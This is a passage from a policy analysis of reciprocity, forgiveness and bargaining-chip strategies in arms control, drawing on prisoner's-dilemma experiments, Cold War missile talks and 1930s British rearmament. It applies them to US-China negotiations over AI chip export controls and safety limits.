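Forgiving a third of violations achieves most of the possible improvement and still leaves the exploiter worse off than if it had cooperated. If half are forgiven, the exploiter does as well by arming as by cooperating. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, also found, more generally, that the strategies that cope best with errors tend to be the most forgiving, which makes them easier to exploit.

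Contrition gives an exploiter fewer opportunities, since a contrite player still punishes every unprovoked violation. But it helps only if the side at fault knows it. A government usually finds out when one of its own commanders has exceeded orders, but in the example above, Beijing had done nothing wrong and had no reason to accept American retaliation quietly. An exploiter could also violate an agreement and claim to be punishing the contrite state for something it had done. Contrition therefore depends on a record of events that both sides accept, which is another reason to want a working incident channel.

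### How people play when mistakes happen

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle such errors. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The chance of a reversal was one in eight in most versions of the game, one in 16 in another, and zero in another. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner had defected on purpose. Each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

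Errors made people more patient. Without errors, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42 per cent of the time. The figure was 77 per cent when the computer reversed one move in 16 and 66 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Overall cooperation was 78 per cent without errors, 82 per cent at the lower error rate and 59 per cent at the higher one.

Whether patience helped a player depended on how much there was to gain from cooperation. Cooperating always took 2 points from a player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. Fudenberg and colleagues inferred which strategies people seemed to use, then calculated what each would earn per game against that mix. These are the results for the smallest and largest benefits, at the higher error rate.

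| Strategy | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Never cooperate again after one defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |

When there was little to gain from cooperation, the most suspicious strategy did best and the ranking of strategies reversed completely. In each of the three more rewarding versions, the most successful strategy that people used waited for a second defection before punishing, but it did not always forgive afterwards. When cooperating gave the partner 4 points, the best policy was to tolerate one bad round but stop cooperating for good after two in a row.

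In the most rewarding version, a player who exploited the patient players by defecting in the first round and then playing tit for two tats would have earned 0.2 per cent more than the best cooperative strategy. Hardly anybody tried this. Far more players, about 23 per cent in that version, defected every time, even though this earned the least. Fudenberg and colleagues think that these players cooperated too rarely to discover that cooperating earned more. A government that never tests its rival's willingness to cooperate could likewise miss the gains from cooperation.

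Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online record of replications. But the study's players knew the exact error rate, and a single betrayal cost them only a few cents. Patience is much riskier for a government that doesn't know how often it misreads its rival or how much harm the next violation will do.

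### GRIT

Patience helps preserve cooperation, but it does little for two governments that are already hostile. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for such governments called GRIT, or graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A state announces a series of small concessions and invites its rival to respond in kind. It carries them out on schedule even if the rival does nothing at first. It also keeps the means to retaliate, answers any attack in proportion, and then resumes the concessions. Each concession gives up too little to show much about the state's intentions by itself, so Osgood relied on the state repeatedly doing what it had said it would do.

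Psychologists tested this with simulated opponents. In one experiment, 96 people faced a partner that cooperated half the time for ten rounds. For some of them, the partner then announced a conciliatory policy that included some retaliation, and carried it out. The results supported the prediction that this would increase cooperation, even among people who moved second and could safely exploit the partner's move. In another experiment, with 120 people, adding tit for tat to GRIT showed no advantage.

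The value of retaliation was less clear. In another experiment, a partner that had retaliated in equal measure got more cooperation when it first began making promises than one that had retaliated either more severely or less severely. This advantage soon faded, apparently because the partner did nothing when people exploited its promises. A partner that had never retaliated did about as well.

A softer policy does not always bring more cooperation. In a 1971 experiment that Crescenzi and colleagues describe, teams of students cooperated most with an opponent who played strict tit for tat, and less with opponents who stopped retaliating after two or three rounds. The game had no random errors, so there was less need for forgiveness.

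The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw American policy in 1963 as a real-world test of such ideas. That June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Kennedy's announcement probably helped, but it was far from the only cause. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both superpowers the previous October, and they had agreed to the talks that produced the treaty before he made it.

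### Firm but flexible in real crises

*Influence Strategies, Success, and War* (Leng and Wheeler, 1979) examined 20 serious disputes of the twentieth century and sorted the governments' strategies into bullying, appeasing, reciprocating, and trial and error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid both war and diplomatic defeat. Leng later studied 40 crises between 1816 and 1980 and again favoured a "firm-but-flexible" form of reciprocity, in which a state resists threats but responds to offers.

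The timing of concessions also seems to matter. In *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, Leng (1993) linked success to showing resolve before offering any concession and to stating intentions openly. Osgood would have agreed about openness but wanted the concession first. They may both be right, since Leng studied military crises, where an early concession can look like surrender, while Osgood was trying to reduce long-standing tension.

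Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, analysed 58 crises in which a state tried to prevent an attack on an ally or another country it protected. Reciprocity in diplomacy and military moves contributed strongly to success. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had previously backed down under pressure from the same opponent or had been intransigent.

Two clashes on the border of Manchukuo, the Japanese puppet state in north-east China, illustrate the military side. In June 1937 Soviet troops seized some islands in a branch of the Amur river. Japan sent forces to match them and demanded that the Soviet troops leave, which they did. In July 1938 Soviet troops occupied a disputed hill. Japan, by then fighting a large war in China, did not send forces to match them. The two armies fought, and the Soviet Union kept the hill.

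Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalysed Huth's crises from 1885 to 1983 with a model in which the attacker anticipates whether the defender will fight. They confirmed that two policies helped deterrence: matching an attacker's preparations proportionally, and negotiating without bullying or giving way. When the defending side had three quarters of the attacker's forces, matching raised the estimated chance of deterrence from almost nothing to near certainty, while the negotiating policy made no difference. When the defending side was a quarter stronger than the attacker, either policy raised the chance from 76 per cent to almost 100. Neither helped a side with half the attacker's forces.

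These jumps are too large to take literally, because the model fits 21 coefficients to 58 crises. The direction is more believable, and suggests that a state needs a certain amount of strength before its bargaining style matters. The model also suggests that building up halfway can be dangerous. The estimated chance of war was 2 per cent when the defending side had half the attacker's strength, where the defender would abandon its ally. It was 96 per cent at three quarters, where the defender would fight but had not yet deterred the attack, and 24 per cent once the defending side was stronger.

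*Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining* (Danilovic and Clare, 2021) examines crises from 1918 to 2015. They tended to end peacefully, without one-sided concessions, when both states combined firmness with flexibility, even if neither followed strict tit for tat. War was most likely when both were firm but inflexible. A government that is firm but flexible therefore cannot count on success if its rival refuses to be flexible.

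### The problem of selection

States choose which crises to enter, and this can distort all these statistics. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) uses this problem to explain a long dispute over how often deterrence succeeds. Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in the 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten cases as genuine attempts at deterrence, with at most two successes. They had excluded many cases in which the threats were not very credible.

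Fearon argued that credible threats should fail more often once a crisis has begun. Suppose a defender is so clearly determined that only ten of 100 possible challengers start a crisis, and eight of those attack. A weaker-looking defender faces 60 challengers, 30 of which attack. The determined defender succeeds in only a fifth of its crises and the weaker-looking one in half, although the determined one suffers far fewer attacks. A study of crises alone misses most of what a strong reputation achieves, because it leaves out the challengers who were deterred from starting one.

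Signorino and Tarar acknowledged that their model begins after the first threat. They also found a likely selection effect. Attackers seemed more willing to fight when the defender had a formal alliance with the threatened state, perhaps because an alliance deters all but the most determined attackers.

This objection applies less to the findings on bargaining style, because a challenger knows about an alliance before it starts a crisis but can only guess whether the defender will match its troop movements or offer a compromise. But defenders also choose how to respond. If they tend to be flexible with opponents who already look ready to settle, flexibility will seem more effective than it is. The laboratory studies avoid this problem because the researchers decided how the simulated partners would behave, but the stakes were tiny. A firm but flexible style is therefore a reasonable default,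 though its true effect is probably smaller than the crisis statistics suggest.

### Answering violations in AI

Any rule of this kind requires the two governments to agree on what counts as a violation, and in AI they mostly do not. Washington treats chip smuggling as a serious offence, but Beijing never accepted the export controls that smugglers evade and regards the controls themselves as the hostile act. As in the example of alternating retaliation, each can believe it is only retaliating, even if neither has misread the other's moves.

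Even under an agreed limit, violations could stay hidden for months. In the prisoner's dilemma used above, cheating gains 1 extra point per round, and a side that cheats and then goes back to complying loses 2 points for each round of retaliation. If each round is a month, a violation that can't be discovered for six months gains 6 points. If the chance of discovery after that is one in two, retaliation has to last more than six months to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance is one in four, it has to last more than a year. The harder violations are to detect, the longer the retaliation must last, and the more damage it does when the accusation is false.

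It is also hard to tell who is responsible, because companies commit many of the suspected violations. Smuggled chips may pass through a trading company and a data centre in a third country before a private laboratory uses them, and the laboratories accused of copying American models are private too. None of this shows whether Chinese officials ordered the activity, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. If officials were behind one case in four and Washington punished China every time, three quarters of the retaliation would look unprovoked to Beijing. If Washington never held Beijing responsible without proof, officials could safely use companies to do what the government had promised not to do.

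A more patient policy would begin with the intermediary company. Washington could prosecute the company or cut off its supply, send the evidence to Beijing, and ask Beijing to act. If the Chinese government had not approved the violation, it could show something like contrition by punishing the company too. An expansionist government might sacrifice one company to protect a larger operation, so a second, similar violation would be much stronger evidence of government involvement than the first. The United States would have to accept the same treatment, because if an American laboratory broke an agreed limit, Chinese officials would be just as unsure whether the White House had known.

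Patience with violations is dangerous if a single one could settle the contest. In the same prisoner's dilemma, a cheater gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round if the rival retaliates, so it comes out ahead on average when the chance of a next round is below one half. If the rival forgives a third of violations, that threshold rises to three quarters. A government that expected a breakthrough to leave its rival unable to respond would think a next round very unlikely, so the threat of later punishment would hardly restrain it.

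Washington can therefore wait for a second offence before responding to a late report or a few hundred smuggled chips, but waiting would be unwise with a secret training run that might wipe out a lead of six or seven months before anyone noticed. To guard against such a run, it needs either inspections quick enough to catch it in progress or enough chips and research in reserve to recover from it.

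## Using a buildup to obtain an agreement

Retaliation and forgiveness can keep cooperation going, but a rival that already has an advantage may see no reason to start cooperating. A government can try to create a reason by building something the rival fears and offering to give it up. Negotiators use the term "bargaining chip" for a weapon or measure that a state adopts or keeps in order to trade it away.

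### How the trade works

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state gets 4 if it alone is armed, 3 if neither side is, and 2 if both are. A rival that is the only armed side will reject a mutual limit, because agreeing would cut its result from 4 to 3. Once the other side begins to build, the rival expects to get 2 without a limit, so the 3 it would get from agreeing becomes attractive. The offer to stop building matters as much as the weapons, because if the buildup will go ahead regardless, disarming would leave the rival with only 1, and it will keep its weapons.

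The rival also has to believe that the other side will deploy the weapons. If it gives this a probability of q, its expected payoff from refusing the limit is 4 − 2q, so it should agree only if q is above one half. Harsher terms need a more believable threat. If the agreement would leave the rival with 2.5 instead of 3, q has to be above three quarters.

A state that builds up weapons to obtain an agreement must be willing to give them up. A security seeker should be willing, but an expansionist would prefer to keep its weapons after its rival had scrapped its own. The rival will therefore want both sides to disarm in stages, under inspection. The rival must also believe that the pressure will end if it complies. Even if a government sincerely wants to trade its weapons away, its armed forces or legislature may not.

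The terms have to be clear enough for the rival to know what would stop the buildup, and the rival needs time to act on them. A deadline a few years away leaves time to negotiate before the weapons have bases, crews and political defenders. It also lets the rival wait to see whether the threat collapses without a deal.

### NATO's missiles

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile with three warheads and a range of up to 5,000 kilometres. It could reach western Europe from well inside Soviet territory, and its crews could move and hide it. Its range was just too short to count as intercontinental, so the limits Moscow and Washington were negotiating did not cover it. In October 1977 Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned that equality in long-range weapons made the imbalance within Europe more dangerous. Some West Germans feared that an American president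 would not risk losing a US city to save a German one.

NATO ministers responded in Brussels on 12 December 1979 with what they called "two parallel and complementary approaches". The United States would deploy 108 launchers for Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany, replacing an older type, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles: 160 in Britain, 112 in Italy, 96 in West Germany, and 48 each in Belgium and the Netherlands. According to NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979), the ministers also announced the withdrawal of 1,000 American nuclear warheads and proposed talks on limiting Soviet and American missiles of this range. Deployment would begin in late 1983, which left four years to negotiate.

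It was unclear how willing NATO was to trade all of the new missiles. The British government told Parliament the next day that some modernisation of NATO's nuclear forces was "essential" (Hansard, 1979). Moscow at first refused to talk. Leonid Zamyatin, a Soviet spokesman, said that NATO's decision had "destroyed the basis for negotiations" (The Press, *Soviets reaffirm stand*, 1979). Preliminary talks nevertheless opened in Geneva in October 1980.

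In November 1981 President Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Moscow would have had to destroy existing weapons in return for NATO not deploying new ones. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, was sceptical but accepted the proposal because it would put Moscow on the defensive in the contest for European opinion. The two sides made several more proposals over the next two years.

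| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Zero option: no new NATO missiles, no Soviet missiles of this range | Moscow refused |
| 1982 | Soviet plan: a limit in Europe of 600 missiles and aircraft a side by 1985 and 300 by 1990 | Washington refused |
| Summer 1982 | Informal plan: 75 launchers a side in Europe, no Pershing IIs, 90 Soviet launchers in Asia | Both governments refused |
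| Early 1983 | American interim plan: 450 warheads a side worldwide | Moscow refused |
| Autumn 1983 | American limit of 420; Soviet offer to cut 572 warheads if NATO deployed nothing | No agreement |

The chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out an informal plan during a walk in the Jura mountains. It would have allowed the United States 300 warheads on slow cruise missiles and the Soviet Union 225 on fast ballistic ones. The Pentagon objected to giving up the Pershing II while the Soviet Union kept some SS-20s. Reagan withdrew his initial support, and Moscow also rejected the plan.

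Protests in western Europe gave Soviet leaders a reason to hold out, because the protesters might stop the deployment without any Soviet concession. By 1983 a West German appeal against the missiles had gained five million signatures, and that October hundreds of thousands of people marched in several capitals. In the earlier calculation, the protests lowered q, while the zero option's harsh terms required it to be high.

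West Germany's parliament approved the deployment on 22 November 1983. The first Pershing IIs arrived, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

US-Soviet relations were already at their worst in years. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Soviet officials feared that Pershing IIs could destroy command centres within minutes of launch. A US intelligence review in 1990 concluded that American actions might have put relations on a hair trigger, though some historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Either way, NATO's deployment added to Soviet fear, as the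 spiral model would predict.

Gorbachev revived the negotiations. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he and Reagan agreed in principle to remove these missiles from Europe, but Gorbachev made the deal conditional on limits to American missile defence. He dropped this condition in February 1987. On 8 December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and were permanently stationed outside one missile plant in each country.

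Those who credit NATO's pressure can point out that the treaty closely resembled the zero option, which the Soviet Union had rejected six years earlier. It had offered nothing similar before NATO had missiles to trade. It also agreed to return to talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power.

Others give more credit to Gorbachev's change of outlook. He accepted unequal cuts and close inspection, which earlier Soviet leaders had resisted. If pressure alone had been enough, Moscow should have settled in late 1983, once the missiles had arrived and the threat was no longer in doubt. Gorbachev's later unilateral cuts also suggest that he might have given up some SS-20s without getting anything in return.

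The INF Treaty probably required both NATO's missiles and Gorbachev. The missiles allowed him to show his generals that he had gained something, and he was willing to accept terms that his predecessors had refused. But the evidence for his role is stronger than the evidence for the missiles' role. Historians can compare Soviet policy under the same pressure before and after he took power, but they cannot observe what he would have done without that pressure.

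The inspections ended in 2001. In October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. His administration also cited China's missiles, which the treaty did not limit. The United States left in August 2019, and Russia declared in August 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits.

### Safeguard and multiple warheads

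A decade before NATO's decision, the United States entered arms talks with two new technologies it could trade. One was Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. The other was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. American negotiators traded most of Safeguard but kept the MIRV.

President Nixon announced the Safeguard missile defense system in March 1969. It replaced a plan to defend cities, which had angered suburban residents who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. Many scientists thought Safeguard would not work, partly because an attacker could destroy its radars. That August it survived in the Senate by a single vote. As support weakened, officials increasingly argued that cancelling the system would leave American negotiators with nothing to trade.

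Soviet leaders worried about American missile defence and wanted an agreement on defences alone, but Nixon insisted on limiting offensive weapons as well. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and agreed to a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. They later cut the allowance to one site each. The United States completed its Safeguard site in North Dakota in 1975, but the House of Representatives voted to shut it down almost as soon as it was ready. It is hard to know how much Safeguard contributed to the agreement, because Moscow had its own reasons to avoid an expensive race in defences.

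The MIRV had much stronger support. It offered the air force and navy many more warheads without the expense of new silos or submarines, and there were no local residents to object to it. The United States first tested it in 1968 and was several years ahead of the Soviet Union. In 1970 Washington proposed a ban on testing and deployment, but only with on-site inspection, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. Moscow proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have let it catch up through testing. Neither government tried hard to reach a compromise, and American forces began deploying the new missiles that June.

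The United States had justified the MIRV partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty largely removed that reason in 1972, but by then the armed services had built their plans around the extra warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and put it on very large missiles, which US officials later feared could destroy most US land-based missiles in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

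A government is most willing to bargain away a weapon when it doubts the weapon's value. Safeguard had powerful opponents at home, and its supporters needed the negotiations to justify it. The MIRV was cheap and useful and gave the United States a lead, so few officials thought that anything Moscow might offer would be worth more. Once it was deployed, the armed services had more reason to oppose giving it up.

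Support can also build up for a weapon that officials intended to trade away, as it did for the long-range cruise missile. Kissinger promoted the missile in 1973 partly as a bargaining chip, but the armed services came to value it and resisted giving it up. The INF Treaty eventually banned the ground-launched version but not the air- and sea-launched ones.

### What Washington could trade in AI

The United States could offer three obvious things in return for Chinese limits on AI: its export controls, its data-centre capacity, and models that American companies have not released. A concession is safer if Washington can reverse it when China cheats, and China needs to be able to see that Washington has carried it out. It also helps if the two sides can divide the trade into small steps, so neither loses much if the other stops cooperating.

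| | Reversible | Visible to China | Divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Washington can quickly restore a rule, but cannot recover chips already sold | The rules are public; enforcement is harder to see | Yes, by chip type, quantity or buyer |
| Data-centre capacity | Owners can switch a site off and on, but scrapping it is expensive | Satellites and power use show the site, but not the work | Yes, by site or power limit |
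| A withheld model | A company can suspend access, but cannot recall published weights | Outsiders cannot judge the model or know who is using it | Partly, by user or permitted task |

Export controls are the most practical of these because Washington can ease them in small steps. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). If Washington licensed a year's supply in quarterly batches and China broke the agreement in the first quarter, it would have received only a quarter of the chips.

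Rented compute would be a safer concession than chips because Washington could withdraw it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, explained that a ban on new chip sales takes a few years to have its full effect because the buyer keeps the chips it has, whereas an American cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer at once. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, objected that the company might not know which customers were Chinese, and McGuire agreed that this was a problem. Any such deal would therefore need reliable checks on customers' identities.

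Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives some idea of how much the controls might matter to China. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, so its ratios differ from those for leading laboratories. In one scenario, Washington takes a commercial approach and lets Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces its controls and withdraws the H200 licences.

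| American advantage in total compute, 2030 | Chinese firms rent from US companies | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| China's own chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| China's own chip production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

The commercial approach would more than triple China's compute if Chinese production grows slowly, but increase it by only about two thirds if production grows quickly, assuming American compute is about the same in both scenarios. Beijing will therefore concede less for access to American compute if it expects its own chip industry to succeed. The controls may be worth more in a trade now than in 2030.

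Export controls may already be worth less in bargaining than American officials assume. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have weakened them, and that Washington changes policy so often that even allies find it hard to plan. China has also avoided buying H200s while it develops its own chips, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. But refusing second-best chips does not show that China would refuse the best ones, or the machines to make them. McGuire points out that Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage of compute.

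Washington has already traded parts of its export controls, though not for limits on AI. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), Washington suspended a rule restricting exports to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in October 2025, while Beijing paused new restrictions on rare earths. Rare earths are metals needed for products ranging from motors to guided missiles.

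China has used its own export controls to put pressure on Washington. In 2025 Beijing added several rare earths to its list of controlled exports after Trump raised tariffs, then stopped the exports entirely after Washington clarified its rules on Huawei's AI chips, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. If Washington threatens tighter chip controls to obtain a safety agreement, Beijing can threaten to cut off rare earths again. The two governments might then agree to ease both sets of controls, which would leave Washington with fewer concessions to offer in exchange for a safety agreement.

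Data centres would be easier to watch, but American companies are building them to make money, so Beijing expects the construction to continue whatever China does. Few people would believe an American promise to stop. Many Americans do not want data centres nearby, just as many did not want missile-defence sites near them in the 1960s. Rhodium Group mentions a growing backlash before the November 2026 elections. Local opposition could make a limit on new sites easier to accept, but it could also stop some sites without any Chinese concession. Moscow once hoped European protesters would stop NATO's missiles in the same way.

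A withheld model is the weakest of the three. In 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Washington could promise to keep such a model out of use, but China could not check whether American intelligence agencies were using it. Offering Chinese engineers limited access to find flaws in their own power grids would be more useful, though the same access might help them attack American networks. MacCarthy writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that this fear was partly why US officials began controlling releases.

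### Who would trade the controls

Goldstein and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) came closest to applying NATO's 1979 approach to AI. They argued that China would not accept an agreement to slow AI development if it left China permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a mutual agreement.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would widen the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Washington could, for example, threaten such enforcement while offering to keep the ratio near six if China accepted checks on its largest training sites. The offer should be easier to defend in Washington because it would preserve the American lead. China might still reject it for the reason Goldstein and Salib gave, that China would remain well behind. To make the agreement attractive to China, Washington might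 have to let the ratio fall over time.

Mallaby also wants an agreement on AI safety, like those between Washington and Moscow on nuclear weapons, and argues that the chip controls have failed, according to The Wire China. If the controls have failed completely, Washington would lose nothing by offering to lift them in exchange for an agreement. But Beijing would have little reason to make concessions for their removal, because they would not be holding China back.

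Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes relaxing the export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Rhodium Group, the reasoning is that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too, and the controls are a way to bring that about. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the argument does not depend on its motives. If easing the controls allowed China to catch up while American companies were going slowly, the United States could lose its lead by keeping the agreement.

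Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, thinks export controls have already helped persuade China to negotiate. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he described meetings in which Chinese advisers and laboratory directors complained about the controls and then asked to talk about managing risks. He thinks the first official talks, in 2024, achieved nothing because Washington lacked leverage. Beall's account is some evidence that Beijing wants relief from the controls, but it does not show that the controls caused Beijing's interest in safety, since AI had also become much more dangerous by 2026. Beall also wants Washington to tighten the controls while the two countries cooperate on a few shared dangers. But if Washington will tighten them whatever China does, the controls give China no reason to make concessions.

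Others want to keep safety talks entirely separate from trade. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips", and that each side should simply learn what the other fears and how it is addressing those fears. The column notes that a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Linking the talks to chip controls would strengthen that suspicion, and a trade dispute could then end the talks.

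The Center for American Progress also proposed steps that require no change to the controls, including an emergency channel, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, and a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control. Separate talks make sense for these measures, which both sides want anyway. Such talks are less likely to produce limits that would keep China behind, because China would need something in return for accepting them.

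Export controls have far more political support in Washington than Safeguard had. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict foreign companies' remote access to controlled chips, according to Tech Policy Press. *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* (Wilkins, 2026) found that almost every US lawmaker opposed selling AI chips to Chinese companies. The president has still been able to ease the controls, but a proposed law, the SAFE Chips Act, would lock in the existing restrictions for 30 months. If it passed, Beijing would have less reason to hope that Washington would lift the controls for nothing, but the president could not offer to lift them in return for limits on AI.

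## How engagement can weaken a state's defences

A law like the SAFE Chips Act can stop a state's negotiators from giving too much away, but engagement can weaken the state even when they concede nothing. Talks can reduce public support for military spending. Governments may delay measures that could jeopardise a meeting. Trade and scientific exchange can pass technology to the rival, and an agreement can bind a state that keeps it while the rival cheats.

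Falling public support does serious harm only if voters would otherwise have paid for the weapons and the government cannot make up the lost time once the talks fail. Failed talks can even increase support, because the government can show that it tried to negotiate.

Postponing a measure for two months so that a summit can go ahead usually does little harm. The delay becomes harmful when the state keeps extending it to protect later summits, or when the rival uses the time to stockpile the goods that the measure would have denied it.

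Selling a product to a rival harms the seller's security if the rival could not soon have made it or bought it elsewhere, and if the product adds more to the rival's military strength than the income adds to the seller's. Germany's new Messerschmitt fighter first flew in 1935 with a Rolls-Royce engine, but German firms soon supplied their own engines, so the British one made little difference. Britain's sale of several dozen jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947 did much more damage. Soviet engineers copied them, and by late 1950 fighters powered by the copies were attacking American aircraft over Korea.

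The danger of an agreement depends on how likely the rival is to cheat and how much it can gain before anyone finds out. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a state gets 3 if both sides keep the limit, 2 if both arm, and 1 if it keeps the limit while its rival arms. If the rival cheats with probability c, the agreement has an expected value of 3 − 2c, which is more than the 2 from an arms race only if c is below 50 per cent. A state that keeps enough research going to recover quickly might get 1.75 instead of 1 when its rival cheats. The agreement is then better than an arms race as long as c is below 80 per cent.

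### British rearmament, 1933 to 1939

Britain rearmed while conciliating Germany. The table's British defence spending figures are contemporary ones that Crafts (2012) collected in *UK Defence News, 1920-1938*, except for the 1937–38 total, which comes from Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. The equipment figures come from *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the British official war history. The German figures come from *Populo Spring 2019* (2019) and are for calendar years.

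| Financial year | British defence spending | British spending on equipment and stores | German military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933–34 | £108m | £37m | 1.9bn marks |
| 1934–35 | £114m | £43m | 4.1bn marks |
| 1935–36 | £137m | £61m | 6.0bn marks |
| 1936–37 | £186m | £104m | 10.8bn marks |
| 1937–38 | £262m | £182m | 11.7bn marks |
| 1938–39 | £383m | £273m | 17.2bn marks |

British defence spending rose about three and a half times and German spending ninefold. By the last year, Britain was spending 7.7 per cent of its national income on defence and Germany about 16 per cent.

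Hopes for disarmament at first reduced support for defence spending. Governments began negotiating at a world disarmament conference in Geneva in 1932. In the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll of 1934–35, more than ten million British people backed an all-round reduction in arms. The Labour party remained divided for longer. At its 1936 conference, Hugh Dalton wanted to press ahead with rearmament, while its leader, Clement Attlee, warned that militarism could lead to fascism in Britain, according to Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026).

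But concern for the economy held rearmament back more than the talks did. The Treasury feared that heavy military spending would endanger the recovery from the Depression, and it regarded sound finances as a "fourth arm" that Britain would need in a long war. In 1936 ministers added six months to the schedule of the first serious plan to expand the air force, to avoid disrupting industry. They waited until April 1938 to let factory capacity, rather than money, set the pace of aircraft production. The failure of disarmament helped the case for spending. When the government announced its rearmament policy in 1935, Stanley Baldwin, who became prime minister that June, said Britain's attempt to lead the world by unilateral example had failed.

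The government also did not delay that announcement, although the foreign secretary, John Simon, was due in Berlin a few days later. Hitler postponed the visit, claiming to have a cold. Simon and his colleague Anthony Eden still went three weeks later, although Hitler had by then announced that Germany had an air force and was introducing conscription. According to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, the two ministers came back convinced that Hitler was serious, but the immediate financial response was an extra £1 million.

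### The naval agreement and Munich

On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy up to 35 per cent the size of Britain's. The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having submarines, but the new agreement allowed it up to 45 per cent of Britain's submarine strength, with a right to claim equality later. The Admiralty wanted to limit the German fleet because it also had to prepare for war with Japan. Britain had not consulted France, which now saw its main partner approve a breach of the treaty that was supposed to keep Germany weak.

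Germany cheated on the size of its ships. It told Britain that the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, the international limit, but the ship was about 6,000 tons heavier. Britain kept its own new battleships much closer to the limit. Even so, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement did little to weaken the Royal Navy. German shipyards could not have filled the 35 per cent quota by 1939, and the Treasury restricted British shipbuilding far more than any treaty did. The Admiralty wanted enough ships to face Germany and Japan together, including 20 battleships and battlecruisers by 1942, but the government would not pay for more than 15. The agreement mainly harmed Britain's relations with France. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

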